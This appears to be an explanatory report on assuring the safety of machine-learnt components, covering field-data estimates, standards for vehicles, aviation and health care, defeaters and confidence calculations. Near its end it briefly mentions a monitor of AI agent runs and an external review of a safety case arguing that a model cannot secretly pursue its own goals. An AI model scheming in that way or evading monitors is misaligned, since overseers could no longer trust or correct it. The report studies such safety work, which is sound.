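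The team had no data on how often each hazard occurs, so they estimated the probabilities from experience. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige. The analysis was thorough and the safety argument was well structured, but all five of the lowest claims are marked as undeveloped and have no supporting evidence, although the product was in daily use. The evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' safety teams.

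*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* now provides some of that evidence. It covers 1,613 cases from the three trusts, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. In one part of the study, pathologists made a diagnosis before looking at the software's output. They then changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and the change could have affected treatment for five of them. The assisted cases also took less time to report.

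The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the findings as evidence of safe use. They are good evidence that the software prompts pathologists to reconsider, but weaker evidence about rare harm. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 68% chance of affecting none of 386 patients. Counting changed diagnoses also cannot reveal a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed.

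Pathologists may also come to rely on the software. For now, it hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button, which encourages an independent first look. Jia and colleagues recommend that hospitals log both opinions, record the reasons for disagreements and audit them regularly. Such a log would supply the missing frequencies.

### Estimating performance from field data

CUBICS, which gives a component a separate contract for each situation, is a method for turning such logs into evidence. Herd and colleagues designed it for cars that run a new component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but does not control the car. For a situation with N observations, the uncertainty is 2 / (N + 2), as in the earlier results. The rest consists of a belief, successes / (N + 2), and a disbelief, failures / (N + 2), so the three numbers add up to 1. The estimated success rate is

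belief + a × uncertainty

where a is the rate that engineers assumed before they had any data. The earlier estimates used a = 0.5.

The starting assumption, a, matters only where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk, based on only 22 people, rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the estimate for clear days stayed at 0.65. They also simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values, which confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. On real driving images, bicycles, cars and trucks showed the same pattern as people, with the combined estimate 15 to 25 times as uncertain as a single pooled one.

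A car's situation is not always certain, so CUBICS can divide an observation between several situations. If there is an 80% probability that it is raining, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Errors in this assignment are more dangerous than Herd and colleagues suggest. They report that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not lead to overconfidence. Suppose the car wrongly assigns 1% of the clear-day observations to fog at dawn or dusk, which adds about 42 observations to the original 22. By their formulas, the estimated recall in fog rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.08 to 0.03. The component would look better and more thoroughly tested in the situation where it is weakest. A developer therefore needs separate evidence on how accurately the car recognises rare conditions.

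CUBICS also requires knowing whether each detection was right. In the experiment, people had already labelled the images. In shadow mode, this information would have to come from another sensor, a later review or a human driver's actions, each of which has its own errors.

### What survives when the model changes

CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, which Herd and colleagues name as a limitation. If the detector's recall on clear days fell from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after another 1,000 people, because the 4,242 earlier observations would outweigh the new ones.

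Counts collected before retraining describe the old model. The method for bounding the effect of compression helps little here, because a retrained model usually misses some cases that the old model detected and detects some that the old model missed. If it misses 1% of the cases the old model detected, the bound on its miss rate rises by one percentage point, even if its average performance has improved.

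Other artefacts can remain valid after an update. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to repeat the deployment activities at every update but do not specify how to keep the earlier evidence valid. A reasonable rule is that an artefact stops being valid when the thing it describes changes.

| Artefact | Model retrained on new data | Same model, compressed | Same model, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
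| Hazards and safety requirements | Keep, unless the outputs or known failures change | Keep | Review against local work |
| Data requirements | Keep | Keep | Review |
| Checks on the development data | Repeat on the whole new set | Keep | Review relevance |
| Development log and internal test results | Add to the log; repeat the tests | Add the compression step | Keep |
| Verification data | Keep if the developers have not seen it | Keep | Add local cases |
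| Verification results | Replace | Repeat on the device | Repeat on local inputs |
| Integration tests | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Failure counts from use | Start again | Start again or bound the difference | Count separately |

In the sepsis study, Festor and colleagues followed this rule for the hazards and test results. They kept the four scenarios, changed the reward and measured the unsafe decisions again. The wildfire team would find it harder to choose test data if they retrained their network to work in cities. Once they had studied the failures in Tokyo, they would need urban images from somewhere else for an independent test.

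Hazards stop applying less often, but a new output can create new ones. The tissue map in the prostate software reduced one risk and introduced three more specific hazards, which a developer who only repeated the old tests would have missed. Jia and colleagues also say that an updated algorithm needs a new regulatory review and that pathologists have to learn how its failures differ from those of the earlier version.

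Software can make some of these decisions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and fairness into practice. It describes pipelines that block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or has no verifiable record of its origin. Such a gate is useful for test results, but it checks only the conditions someone has written into it. For example, if the threshold applies to average recall, a model that has become worse in fog can still pass.

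*E-LENS* (2025) also calls for an assurance case to keep up with changes in data and performance. But according to Nirujan and colleagues, existing tools rarely connect warnings from a running system with its development records and the people responsible for it. An engineer may therefore receive an alarm about unfamiliar inputs without being told which claims in the safety case it undermines. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them under realistic conditions.

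Developers can avoid part of the problem by changing the model less often. Once Paige releases a version of its software, the algorithm stays the same at every hospital, so the hospitals can collect evidence about a single model. However, any known weakness stays in the software until the next release, and the pathologists have to work around it.

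## What standards require as evidence

The sepsis and wildfire teams used AMLAS voluntarily and decided for themselves how much evidence was enough. A standards body or regulator can make part of that decision by stating what evidence every developer must produce. Several documents do this for learnt components in road vehicles, aircraft and hospitals. They differ in how much they specify and whether compliance is mandatory.

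### Current editions and legal force

Car makers have two ISO documents to work with. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. Its second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO, so the 2022 edition still applies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. Both documents are voluntary, although a car maker can write either into a supplier's contract.

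UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition extended it to trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard does not cover systems like SMIRK that rely on an attentive driver.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft, so its requirements carry more weight, but those for machine learning are unfinished. Its main guidance is a concept paper that has grown with each issue. An EASA (2026) account for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific still described Issue 03 of the paper as proposed. EASA has also drafted detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes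 its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to health care. This guidance is voluntary for manufacturers, but DCB0129, a standard on clinical risk management, is legally required, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. DCB0129 requires developers to assess the risks of their technology and set up a system for managing them. A related standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that adopt the technology.

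| Document | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Voluntary international standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Voluntary specification |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Voluntary US standard |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | Guidance for applicants |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft specifications |
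| NHS supplement to AMLAS | Last edited in February 2023 | Advice |

### What each requires for training data

Suppose a developer has to support the claim that the training data are sufficient. The documents lead to quite different kinds of evidence.

| Document | Form of the requirement | What the developer would produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A goal | Results showing that the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable |
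| ISO/PAS 8800 | Named work products | Data requirements traced to safety requirements, a safety analysis of the data, and evidence from each phase of the data's life |
| UL 4600 | Prompts to consider | A safety case that deals with data integrity and the validation of learnt functions |
| EASA concept paper | Objectives with suggested means of compliance | Evidence of control over the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of the data |
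| NHS supplement | Advice on the AMLAS artefacts | A clinical review of the data, with explicit attention to bias |

#### ISO 21448

ISO describes ISO 21448 as a general argument framework with guidance. Its advice on machine learning is in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. The developer has to show that the vehicle is safe enough, and the data are sufficient if they lead to that result.

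The developer first chooses a criterion for acceptable risk. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles for doing so:

- the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces
- its benefits outweigh the risks it introduces
- the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable
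- the added risk is small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group

The developer then divides the criterion into validation targets for classes of scenario, such as junctions in the rain.

These principles can require different amounts of data. If a detector already misses fewer stop signs than the system it replaces, the first principle does not require its developers to collect more images, but the third does if another 10,000 images taken in rain would cost little and prevent further misses.

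Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, also show that two standards can require very different amounts of evidence for the same component. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer. ISO 26262 grades hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and this one falls into the lowest category, which has no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the hazard could cause severe injury and drivers cannot always control it. Abbaspour and colleagues trace the hazard to a possible flaw in what the model has learnt. They assume, without measuring it, that the risk is too high, and require several kinds of sensing to confirm the car's location.

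#### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to prescribing evidence about data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out the clauses that a developer must meet to claim conformity. The developer must define a life cycle for the data, identify the properties that matter for safety, and analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate a safety requirement. The data requirements must address those shortcomings and trace back to the safety requirements. The developer records this in four work products: the data life cycle, the evidence from its phases, the evidence from the safety analyses, and the specification of data requirements.

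Another work product lists the system's known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur. The developer must report these to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. The 2025 version of AMLAS has no such artefact.

Hawkins, who also led the AMLAS guidance, applies the specification to the stop-sign detector. The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. The full dataset averages 1,209 images per class, fewer than the 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage in the robustness requirement. Even if every image in an average-sized class showed a different combination, at least 30% of the combinations would be missing, though some of those may be impossible or irrelevant. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images, but the published table of images by rain, fog and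 glare contains no counts, so readers cannot tell how large the gaps were.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine data properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Hawkins organises the data requirements under the four AMLAS properties, which include balance. Balance is not among the nine, so a developer who needs extra stop signs does not have to collect equal numbers of every sign. Abbaspour and colleagues describe splitting consecutive video frames between data sets as a common violation of independence, which is one of the nine. If the German images include several frames of each sign, setting aside 20% at random would put nearly identical pictures in the development and internal test sets. Hawkins does not say how the developers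 avoided this.

Developers can also use ISO/IEC 5259, a general series of standards listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), to measure data quality. The series has separate parts on quality measures, management and governance, but a car maker would still need to connect any of those measures to missed signs.

#### UL 4600

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, requires a safety case built from claims and supplies long lists of prompts, which name topics for the author to consider, including data integrity. It sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard provides criteria for assessing safety cases without dictating what a case looks like. To satisfy it, the stop-sign developers would therefore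 have to explain why their data support their particular claims, rather than hand over a prescribed data report.

The standard also covers safety performance indicators, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* notes. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, the developers could claim that the training images cover the conditions in which the cars drive, and allow at most one frame in 1,000 to show a combination of conditions that the images lack. If the cars send back 50,000 frames and 120 show such a combination, the rate is 2.4 in 1,000, so the claim has failed even if no car has missed a stop sign.

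This improves on a report filed before release because it can show that data are no longer sufficient. But the developer still chooses the threshold and needs a reliable way to recognise the missing combinations.

#### EASA's guidance

EASA's concept paper sets objectives and, where practicable, suggests ways to meet them, according to the trade publication AIN's report on Issue 02 (2024). The agency is likely to accept the ways it suggests. To help applicants meet the objectives, EASA also funded MLEAP, a two-year research project. One of its three tasks produced a grid that helps applicants choose a method, suited to their application, for showing whether data are complete and representative.

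EASA expects the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It applies the same principle to AI-based tools, so a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that logic, a program that labels images automatically might not need qualification if people check every label. If they check only one label in fifty, the developers are relying on the program and need evidence that it is accurate.

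EASA also proposes questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they selected, labelled and protected their data and whether the data are representative. It warns against treating the themes of its framework as separate checklists. A data set can represent the declared operating domain and still be inadequate if pilots use the system outside that domain, so authorities should consider the questions about data and human use together.

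#### The NHS supplement

The NHS supplement recommends that health-care professionals help validate the data by assessing whether they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced from a clinical point of view. It recommends this because an engineer may not notice that a clinically important group of patients is missing.

It also points out that AMLAS does not list bias among its four data properties, and recommends that manufacturers consider bias under each of them. Records from the hospital that will use the model can still be biased, since its equipment, staff, procedures and patients change over the years. Rare variants of a disease also need separate attention. If 20 patients in 10,000 have a rare variant, a model that misses all of them and gets everyone else right is still 99.8% accurate.

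NHS Digital calls its suggestions about whom to involve "not prescriptive" and gives no minimum number of patients per group. It recommends a safety requirement on data drift, meaning a change in the data after deployment, which manufacturers should satisfy during the deployment stage. However, a table in the supplement assigns this requirement to part S6.2 of the AMLAS argument, while the text below the table assigns it to S6.4.

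### The case for prescribing evidence

Prescribed evidence is easier to audit. An assessor can quickly see whether a required document exists, and a program can check a numerical requirement. In Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on data sets, for example, one requirement is at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them fully labelled. In a test case, a set of 11,000 images is large enough but fails because only 9,500 have labels. The check immediately finds the 1,500 unlabelled images, which an assessor could easily miss when reading a paragraph about how thorough the labelling process was.

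Required documents also make it harder to overlook missing evidence. In the safety case for the prostate software, all five lowest-level claims lacked support while a hospital was using the product every day. A list of compulsory work products would have given an assessor a simple reason to ask for that evidence before the software went into use. In the SMIRK case, AMLAS called for a requirements document and verification results. Because the team published both, readers can see that a limit of 1% in the requirements became 3% in the verification results.

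Smaller developers also benefit. A team writing its first safety case may not know that verification data should come from independent people, but it can follow a rule requiring this even if it doesn't yet fully understand why.

But these numerical checks can become box-ticking. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 10,000 images in less than six minutes, so a single drive down a sunny street could satisfy the requirement on size and labels. Abbaspour and colleagues also want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating domain, but they give no calculation for doing so, which leaves the hardest part of the claim to judgement.

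Another requirement concerns partly hidden pedestrians. Labelled samples pass if no more than 70% of the person is hidden. The test cases check that 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails, but a data set in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass them all, as would one from which the developers had deleted everyone just emerging from behind a parked van. Additional requirements could close these gaps, but someone would first have to identify them.

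### The case for letting developers argue

The best argument against detailed prescription is in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, which states that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptable risk are not possible because applications of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project. One chapter covers such arguments, including categories of evidence and the role of numerical targets, and an annex gives an example.

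EASA's experience supports the point about speed. Issue 02 of its concept paper appeared in March 2024, but guidance on reinforcement learning came only with the proposed Issue 03, more than two years later, according to EASA's consultation announcement. The sepsis model that Festor and colleagues assessed in 2022 already used reinforcement learning. A rule about the number of labelled images per class would have been useless to them, but they could still argue from hazardous scenarios and count unsafe decisions.

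Detailed guidance can also go out of date when a document it refers to changes. The NHS supplement advises manufacturers to involve clinicians in artefact EE, the operational scenarios. In the 2025 version of AMLAS, EE is the specification of the deployment platform, so a manufacturer who uses both documents could involve clinicians in the hardware specification instead of the operational scenarios.

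This freedom leaves the writer with a lot to get right, however, and Hawkins's example shows that even an expert can make a mistake. Hawkins specialises in safety cases and belongs to the British committee for the relevant standards. In the example, Hawkins warns that anyone using a composite score must understand how its parts interact, yet sets the familiar limit of 0.90 on mean average precision, which a detector can meet while missing twice as many stop signs as SR1 allows. A developer could copy this requirement into a well-organised argument that includes every work product, and only a reviewer who did the arithmetic would find the problem.

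Such reviewers may be scarce. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents and test evidence they need, and which parts they should leave to independent assessors. An authority without its own machine-learning specialists might reasonably prefer a fixed list, because it can at least enforce that list.

### Where the threshold comes from

Neither approach settles how much evidence is enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Developers are supposed to obtain the rates by following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to the framework, those standards do not provide these rates for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over.

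ISO states that hazard and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and belong to the vehicle level. This division of work makes sense only if the vehicle-level team provides a number. Hawkins's example refers to a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, derived in line with ISO 26262, but never gives the number. ISO 26262 is also an odd source for such a figure because it covers only malfunctions.

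The disagreement about prescription is therefore narrower than it first appears. As with argument patterns, a standard can specify activities in advance more easily than quantities. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires work products without prescribing the argument, and a standard could go further by requiring the calculation behind each number instead of a fixed minimum such as 10,000 images. An assessor could check that the calculation exists as easily as any other document, but would need to understand it to accept it.

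## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An assessor may find a document in every slot of the stop-sign detector's safety case and still not believe the top claim. Some documents may be irrelevant, such as a code-coverage report offered to support a claim about missed signs. Others may be relevant but weak, such as a perfect score on 20 signs. Test results from a dry German summer are poor evidence of how the detector will perform in British rain. If two favourable reports depend on the same mislabelled images, the second adds almost nothing to the first.

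### What a single test result depends on

Suppose testers drive past 3,000 stop signs and the detector finds them all. By the 3/n rule, this supports the claim that it misses at most 0.1% of signs, with 95% confidence. But the result only supports that claim if three further claims hold:

- the signs and conditions in the test represent those the car will meet
- the test platform, including the labels and the scoring software, records misses correctly
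- the testers are independent of the developers, who have not seen the test data

Any of these can be false without visibly changing the result. Suppose 10% of real approaches to a stop sign take place in heavy rain, where the detector misses 2% of signs. It then misses at least 0.2% of all signs, twice the claimed limit, but testing only in dry weather would not reveal this. If the scoring software skips every approach in which the detector reports nothing, it leaves out every miss. If the developers try ten versions on the test data, they can report the one that did best. A detector that misses 0.1% of signs has a 5% chance of a perfect score, but if ten such versions have independent results, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 40%.

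*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a similar example for ordinary software. Its three supporting claims are that the test oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the testers tested the actual software. It adds a "side claim" that nothing else threatens the test process, which a safety case's author has to support with something like a hazard analysis. An author who tried to support that claim for the stop-sign test would soon find that the list above doesn't include testing the actual software. If engineers converted the model to TensorFlow Lite after the test, the 3,000 results are for a different model.

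### Confidence arguments and defeaters

An author can put such supporting claims into a confidence argument in a separate document. In GSN, a small black square on the link between the test result and the claim points to this argument. This keeps the main argument short, but a hurried reader may never look at the confidence argument.

Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for confidence in evidence in their 2021 report. The template replaces the claim that the evidence demonstrates something with two claims: that the evidence purports to demonstrate it, and that the evidence is trustworthy. Competent staff, a good process and careful version control can all support the second claim. But each of these also needs evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could get "horribly recursive".

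Their other template starts from defeaters, the stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recording of the detector missing many signs. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as finding that the testers used an old version of the model. The author starts with some level of confidence in a claim, lists the defeaters, estimates how much doubt they add, and revises the confidence to match. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that the author will often do this by judgement, dealing with each defeater until it no longer matters and then calling the confidence "adequate".

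They also list defeaters for a machine-learnt sensor, drawing partly on workshops with outside experts. Some of them apply directly to the stop-sign test.

| Defeater | Remedy suggested in 2021 | What the stop-sign team could do |
|---|---|---|
| The test equipment has flaws | Validate the test approach and audit the tests | Run the scoring software on recordings with known misses |
| The data do not represent the real world | Compare how features are distributed | Compare the share of rainy approaches in the test and on the road |
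| The trials leave out critical situations | Use known incidents to design tests | Add approaches with the low sun behind the sign |
| The metrics do not measure safety | Justify the link between metric and safety | Show how a missed frame affects braking |

The remedy is less practical for the defeater that performance metrics are hard to compare and combine. The only one listed is further research, which doesn't help a developer who has to decide now whether to release.

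The search for defeaters also has no standard structure, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025), which sorts real examples into seven broad categories that other teams can reuse. A general list will help reviewers remember the common problems, but it will miss some of the worst ones that are specific to one system, such as SMIRK's tendency to reject road workers.

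### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the 2021 templates, and the computer scientist John Rushby have built these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. They want every step of reasoning to be deductive, meaning that the lower claims together guarantee the one above. An argument that goes through the hazards one by one therefore needs a side claim that the list of hazards is complete.

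*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides each use of evidence into two steps. The first uses the evidence to support a claim about "something measured", for example that the detector found all 3,000 signs in the test. The second uses that claim to support one about "something useful", for example that the detector will miss at most 0.1% of signs on the road. Most of the doubts about the stop-sign test concern the second step, which many safety cases leave out.

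To weigh a piece of evidence, they compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One formula they give is the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. A weight near 1 means strong support, 0 means none, and a negative weight means that the evidence counts against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses 0.1% of signs, and the only alternative is that it misses 1%. The probability of detecting all of 100 signs is 90% if the claim is true and 37% if it is false, so the weight is 0.42. For 500 signs, the probabilities are 61% and 0.7%, and the weight is 0.98. But suppose the alternative is that the detector fails only in heavy rain. If all the tests took place in dry weather, the two probabilities are the same and the weight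 is 0, however many signs the tests included.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases. They think rough judgements of low, medium or high bring most of the benefit, because the assessor still has to consider what else could explain the result.

In Assurance 2.0, a case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that the people who wrote it have dealt with every credible doubt and are confident that none remains that could change the decision. Small doubts may stay if someone has examined the risk and accepted it. For example, ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. But the method has no threshold for the weight of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, concludes that practitioners have to propose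 their own thresholds.

The criterion is also much harder to meet for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Their 2024 paper mainly covers conventional systems such as flight controls, and nobody understands a detector with millions of parameters that well. Its developers can still use the side claims and weigh the evidence, but they will probably have to accept larger remaining doubts or rely more on the rest of the vehicle.

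### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers also calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, but they have since developed a supplementary numerical method. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they compare several rules on an example where confidence in three claims is 90%, 85% and 80%. An assessor might assign these figures to the claims that the data are representative, the platform is sound and the testers are independent.

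| Rule | When it is appropriate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract all three doubts from 100% | All the claims must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | 55% |
| Multiply the confidences | All the claims must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Take the average | Each claim covers an equal and separate share of the concerns | 85% |
| Take the highest | The claims address the same concerns | 90% |
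| Multiply the doubts | Each claim supports the conclusion by itself, and they can only fail independently | 99.7% |

Only the first two rules fit the stop-sign test, because the result can be misleading if any of the three claims is false. Averaging would give 85%, which is higher than the confidence in the testers' independence alone. With the same inputs, the rules give answers ranging from 55% to 99.7%.

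Fairly high confidence in a safety case can still leave a lot of risk. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs if the case is right and 5% if it is wrong. For an assessor who is 90% confident in the case, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from the chance that the case is wrong.

These simple rules cannot represent complicated dependencies, but a Bayesian network can. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain matter and arrows for the dependencies between them. The assessor supplies the probabilities, and software calculates the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby show one for software testing, in which an incorrect program passes its tests 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% if it is bad. They report that an incorrect program passes 33% of the time overall, but the overall figure must lie between 5% and 30%, and their inputs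 give about 14%. They say the inputs were "plucked from the air", so no real decision depends on them, but two specialists still overlooked the error in a network with only a handful of nodes.

Belief functions, the other main approach, divide a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as CUBICS does. If an assessor has 70% belief and 10% disbelief that the data are representative, the remaining 20% is uncertainty. Further evidence could therefore raise the belief to at most 90%, which is called the plausibility of the claim. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining such judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider them poorly suited to the reasoning steps above the evidence.

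#### The case against the numbers, and the replies

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 numerical methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where each method gives an implausible answer and found them for nine methods. The other three had no worked example that the reviewers could fairly adapt.

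Averages illustrate two of their objections. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the engineers have dealt with each of 19 hazards, but only 5% confident about the twentieth. The average is 94%, although one hazard is almost certainly still there. The average can also depend on how an author divides up the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, although the system is no safer. They also found that in one method based on Bayesian networks, lowering confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

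Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. No reviewer would accept a claim with 5% confidence, so the calculation would never happen. They also multiply by the confidence in the side claim, so a bad list of hazards would bring the total close to zero. They dismiss the example of the ten smaller claims as contrived, but their weighted formula offers a better answer. If each claim's weight is its share of the risk, splitting a claim also splits its weight, and the total stays at 72.5%.

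The first reply is only partly convincing. Reviewers might well accept a claim at 70% confidence, and if 19 other claims were at 99%, the average would still be about 98%. A reader therefore has to look at the individual figures as well as the average.

Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers had interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

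Graydon and Holloway mainly called for controlled experiments or historical studies, since a worked example cannot show that a method is reliable. The 2025 report answers their counterexamples with derivations and more worked examples, so that evidence is still missing. Until it exists, the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest claim in a case than for deciding whether to release a car.

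### When a second kind of evidence adds support

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate lines of evidence, or "legs". In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail to support the claim is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

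Independence matters more when each leg is weak. Two legs at 49% give 74% together if they are independent. If they are not, the figure could be anywhere from 49% (if they cover the same concerns) to 98% (if they cover entirely different ones).

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by their confidence that the testing and static analysis are independent. At 90% confidence, the result is about 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. That makes little sense here, because testing would still support 95% even if the static analysis added nothing. A more reasonable estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

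For learnt components, the labels are a likely source of shared flaws. Suppose two tests of the stop-sign detector, one on a track and one on public roads, each leave 10% doubt, and half of that doubt is about the labelling guidelines that both tests use. Together they leave about 5.3% doubt, compared with 1% if they were independent. Further tests with the same guidelines could not bring it below 5%, but a second team with its own guidelines could.

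Huang (2026) reports in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that a monitor and the benchmark's own scoring program flagged the same 161 of 456 recorded customer-service runs by AI agents as failures. If their judgments were independent, the expected overlap would be 93 runs. Huang attributes the agreement to shared labels and does not count it as independent confirmation.

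An assessor can look for such flaws by asking which single mistake would make both reports wrong. In the SMIRK case, an unrealistic simulator could undermine both the verification results and the system tests. Adding artificial fog to the stop-sign detector's verification images tests a new condition but keeps any labeling errors. Records of human drivers braking at signs that the detector missed would be a more independent check, though they have errors of their own.

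### How well reviewers find flaws

All these methods rely on reviewers noticing what is wrong, which is often a huge task. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers usually know less about the system than the people who wrote the safety case. They may spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment on its presentation instead of its content.

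There is little evidence on how many flaws reviewers find. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski, who asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same argument again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The results of Cyra and Górski's numerical method differed from the students' judgements by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points, but they had used the same data to set up the method. The experiment also measured consistency, which does not show how many flaws reviewers find, because a reviewer can overlook the same flaw every time.

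Opinions are even weaker evidence. In a survey of 21 safety experts who had seen only a presentation of another method, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four models review cases from health care, the car industry and computing. The study scored how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not the share of flaws they found. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones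 would probably do better.

People can also find important problems when they have enough time. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They criticised the argument for relying heavily on behavioural tests that only weakly supported its claims about real use.

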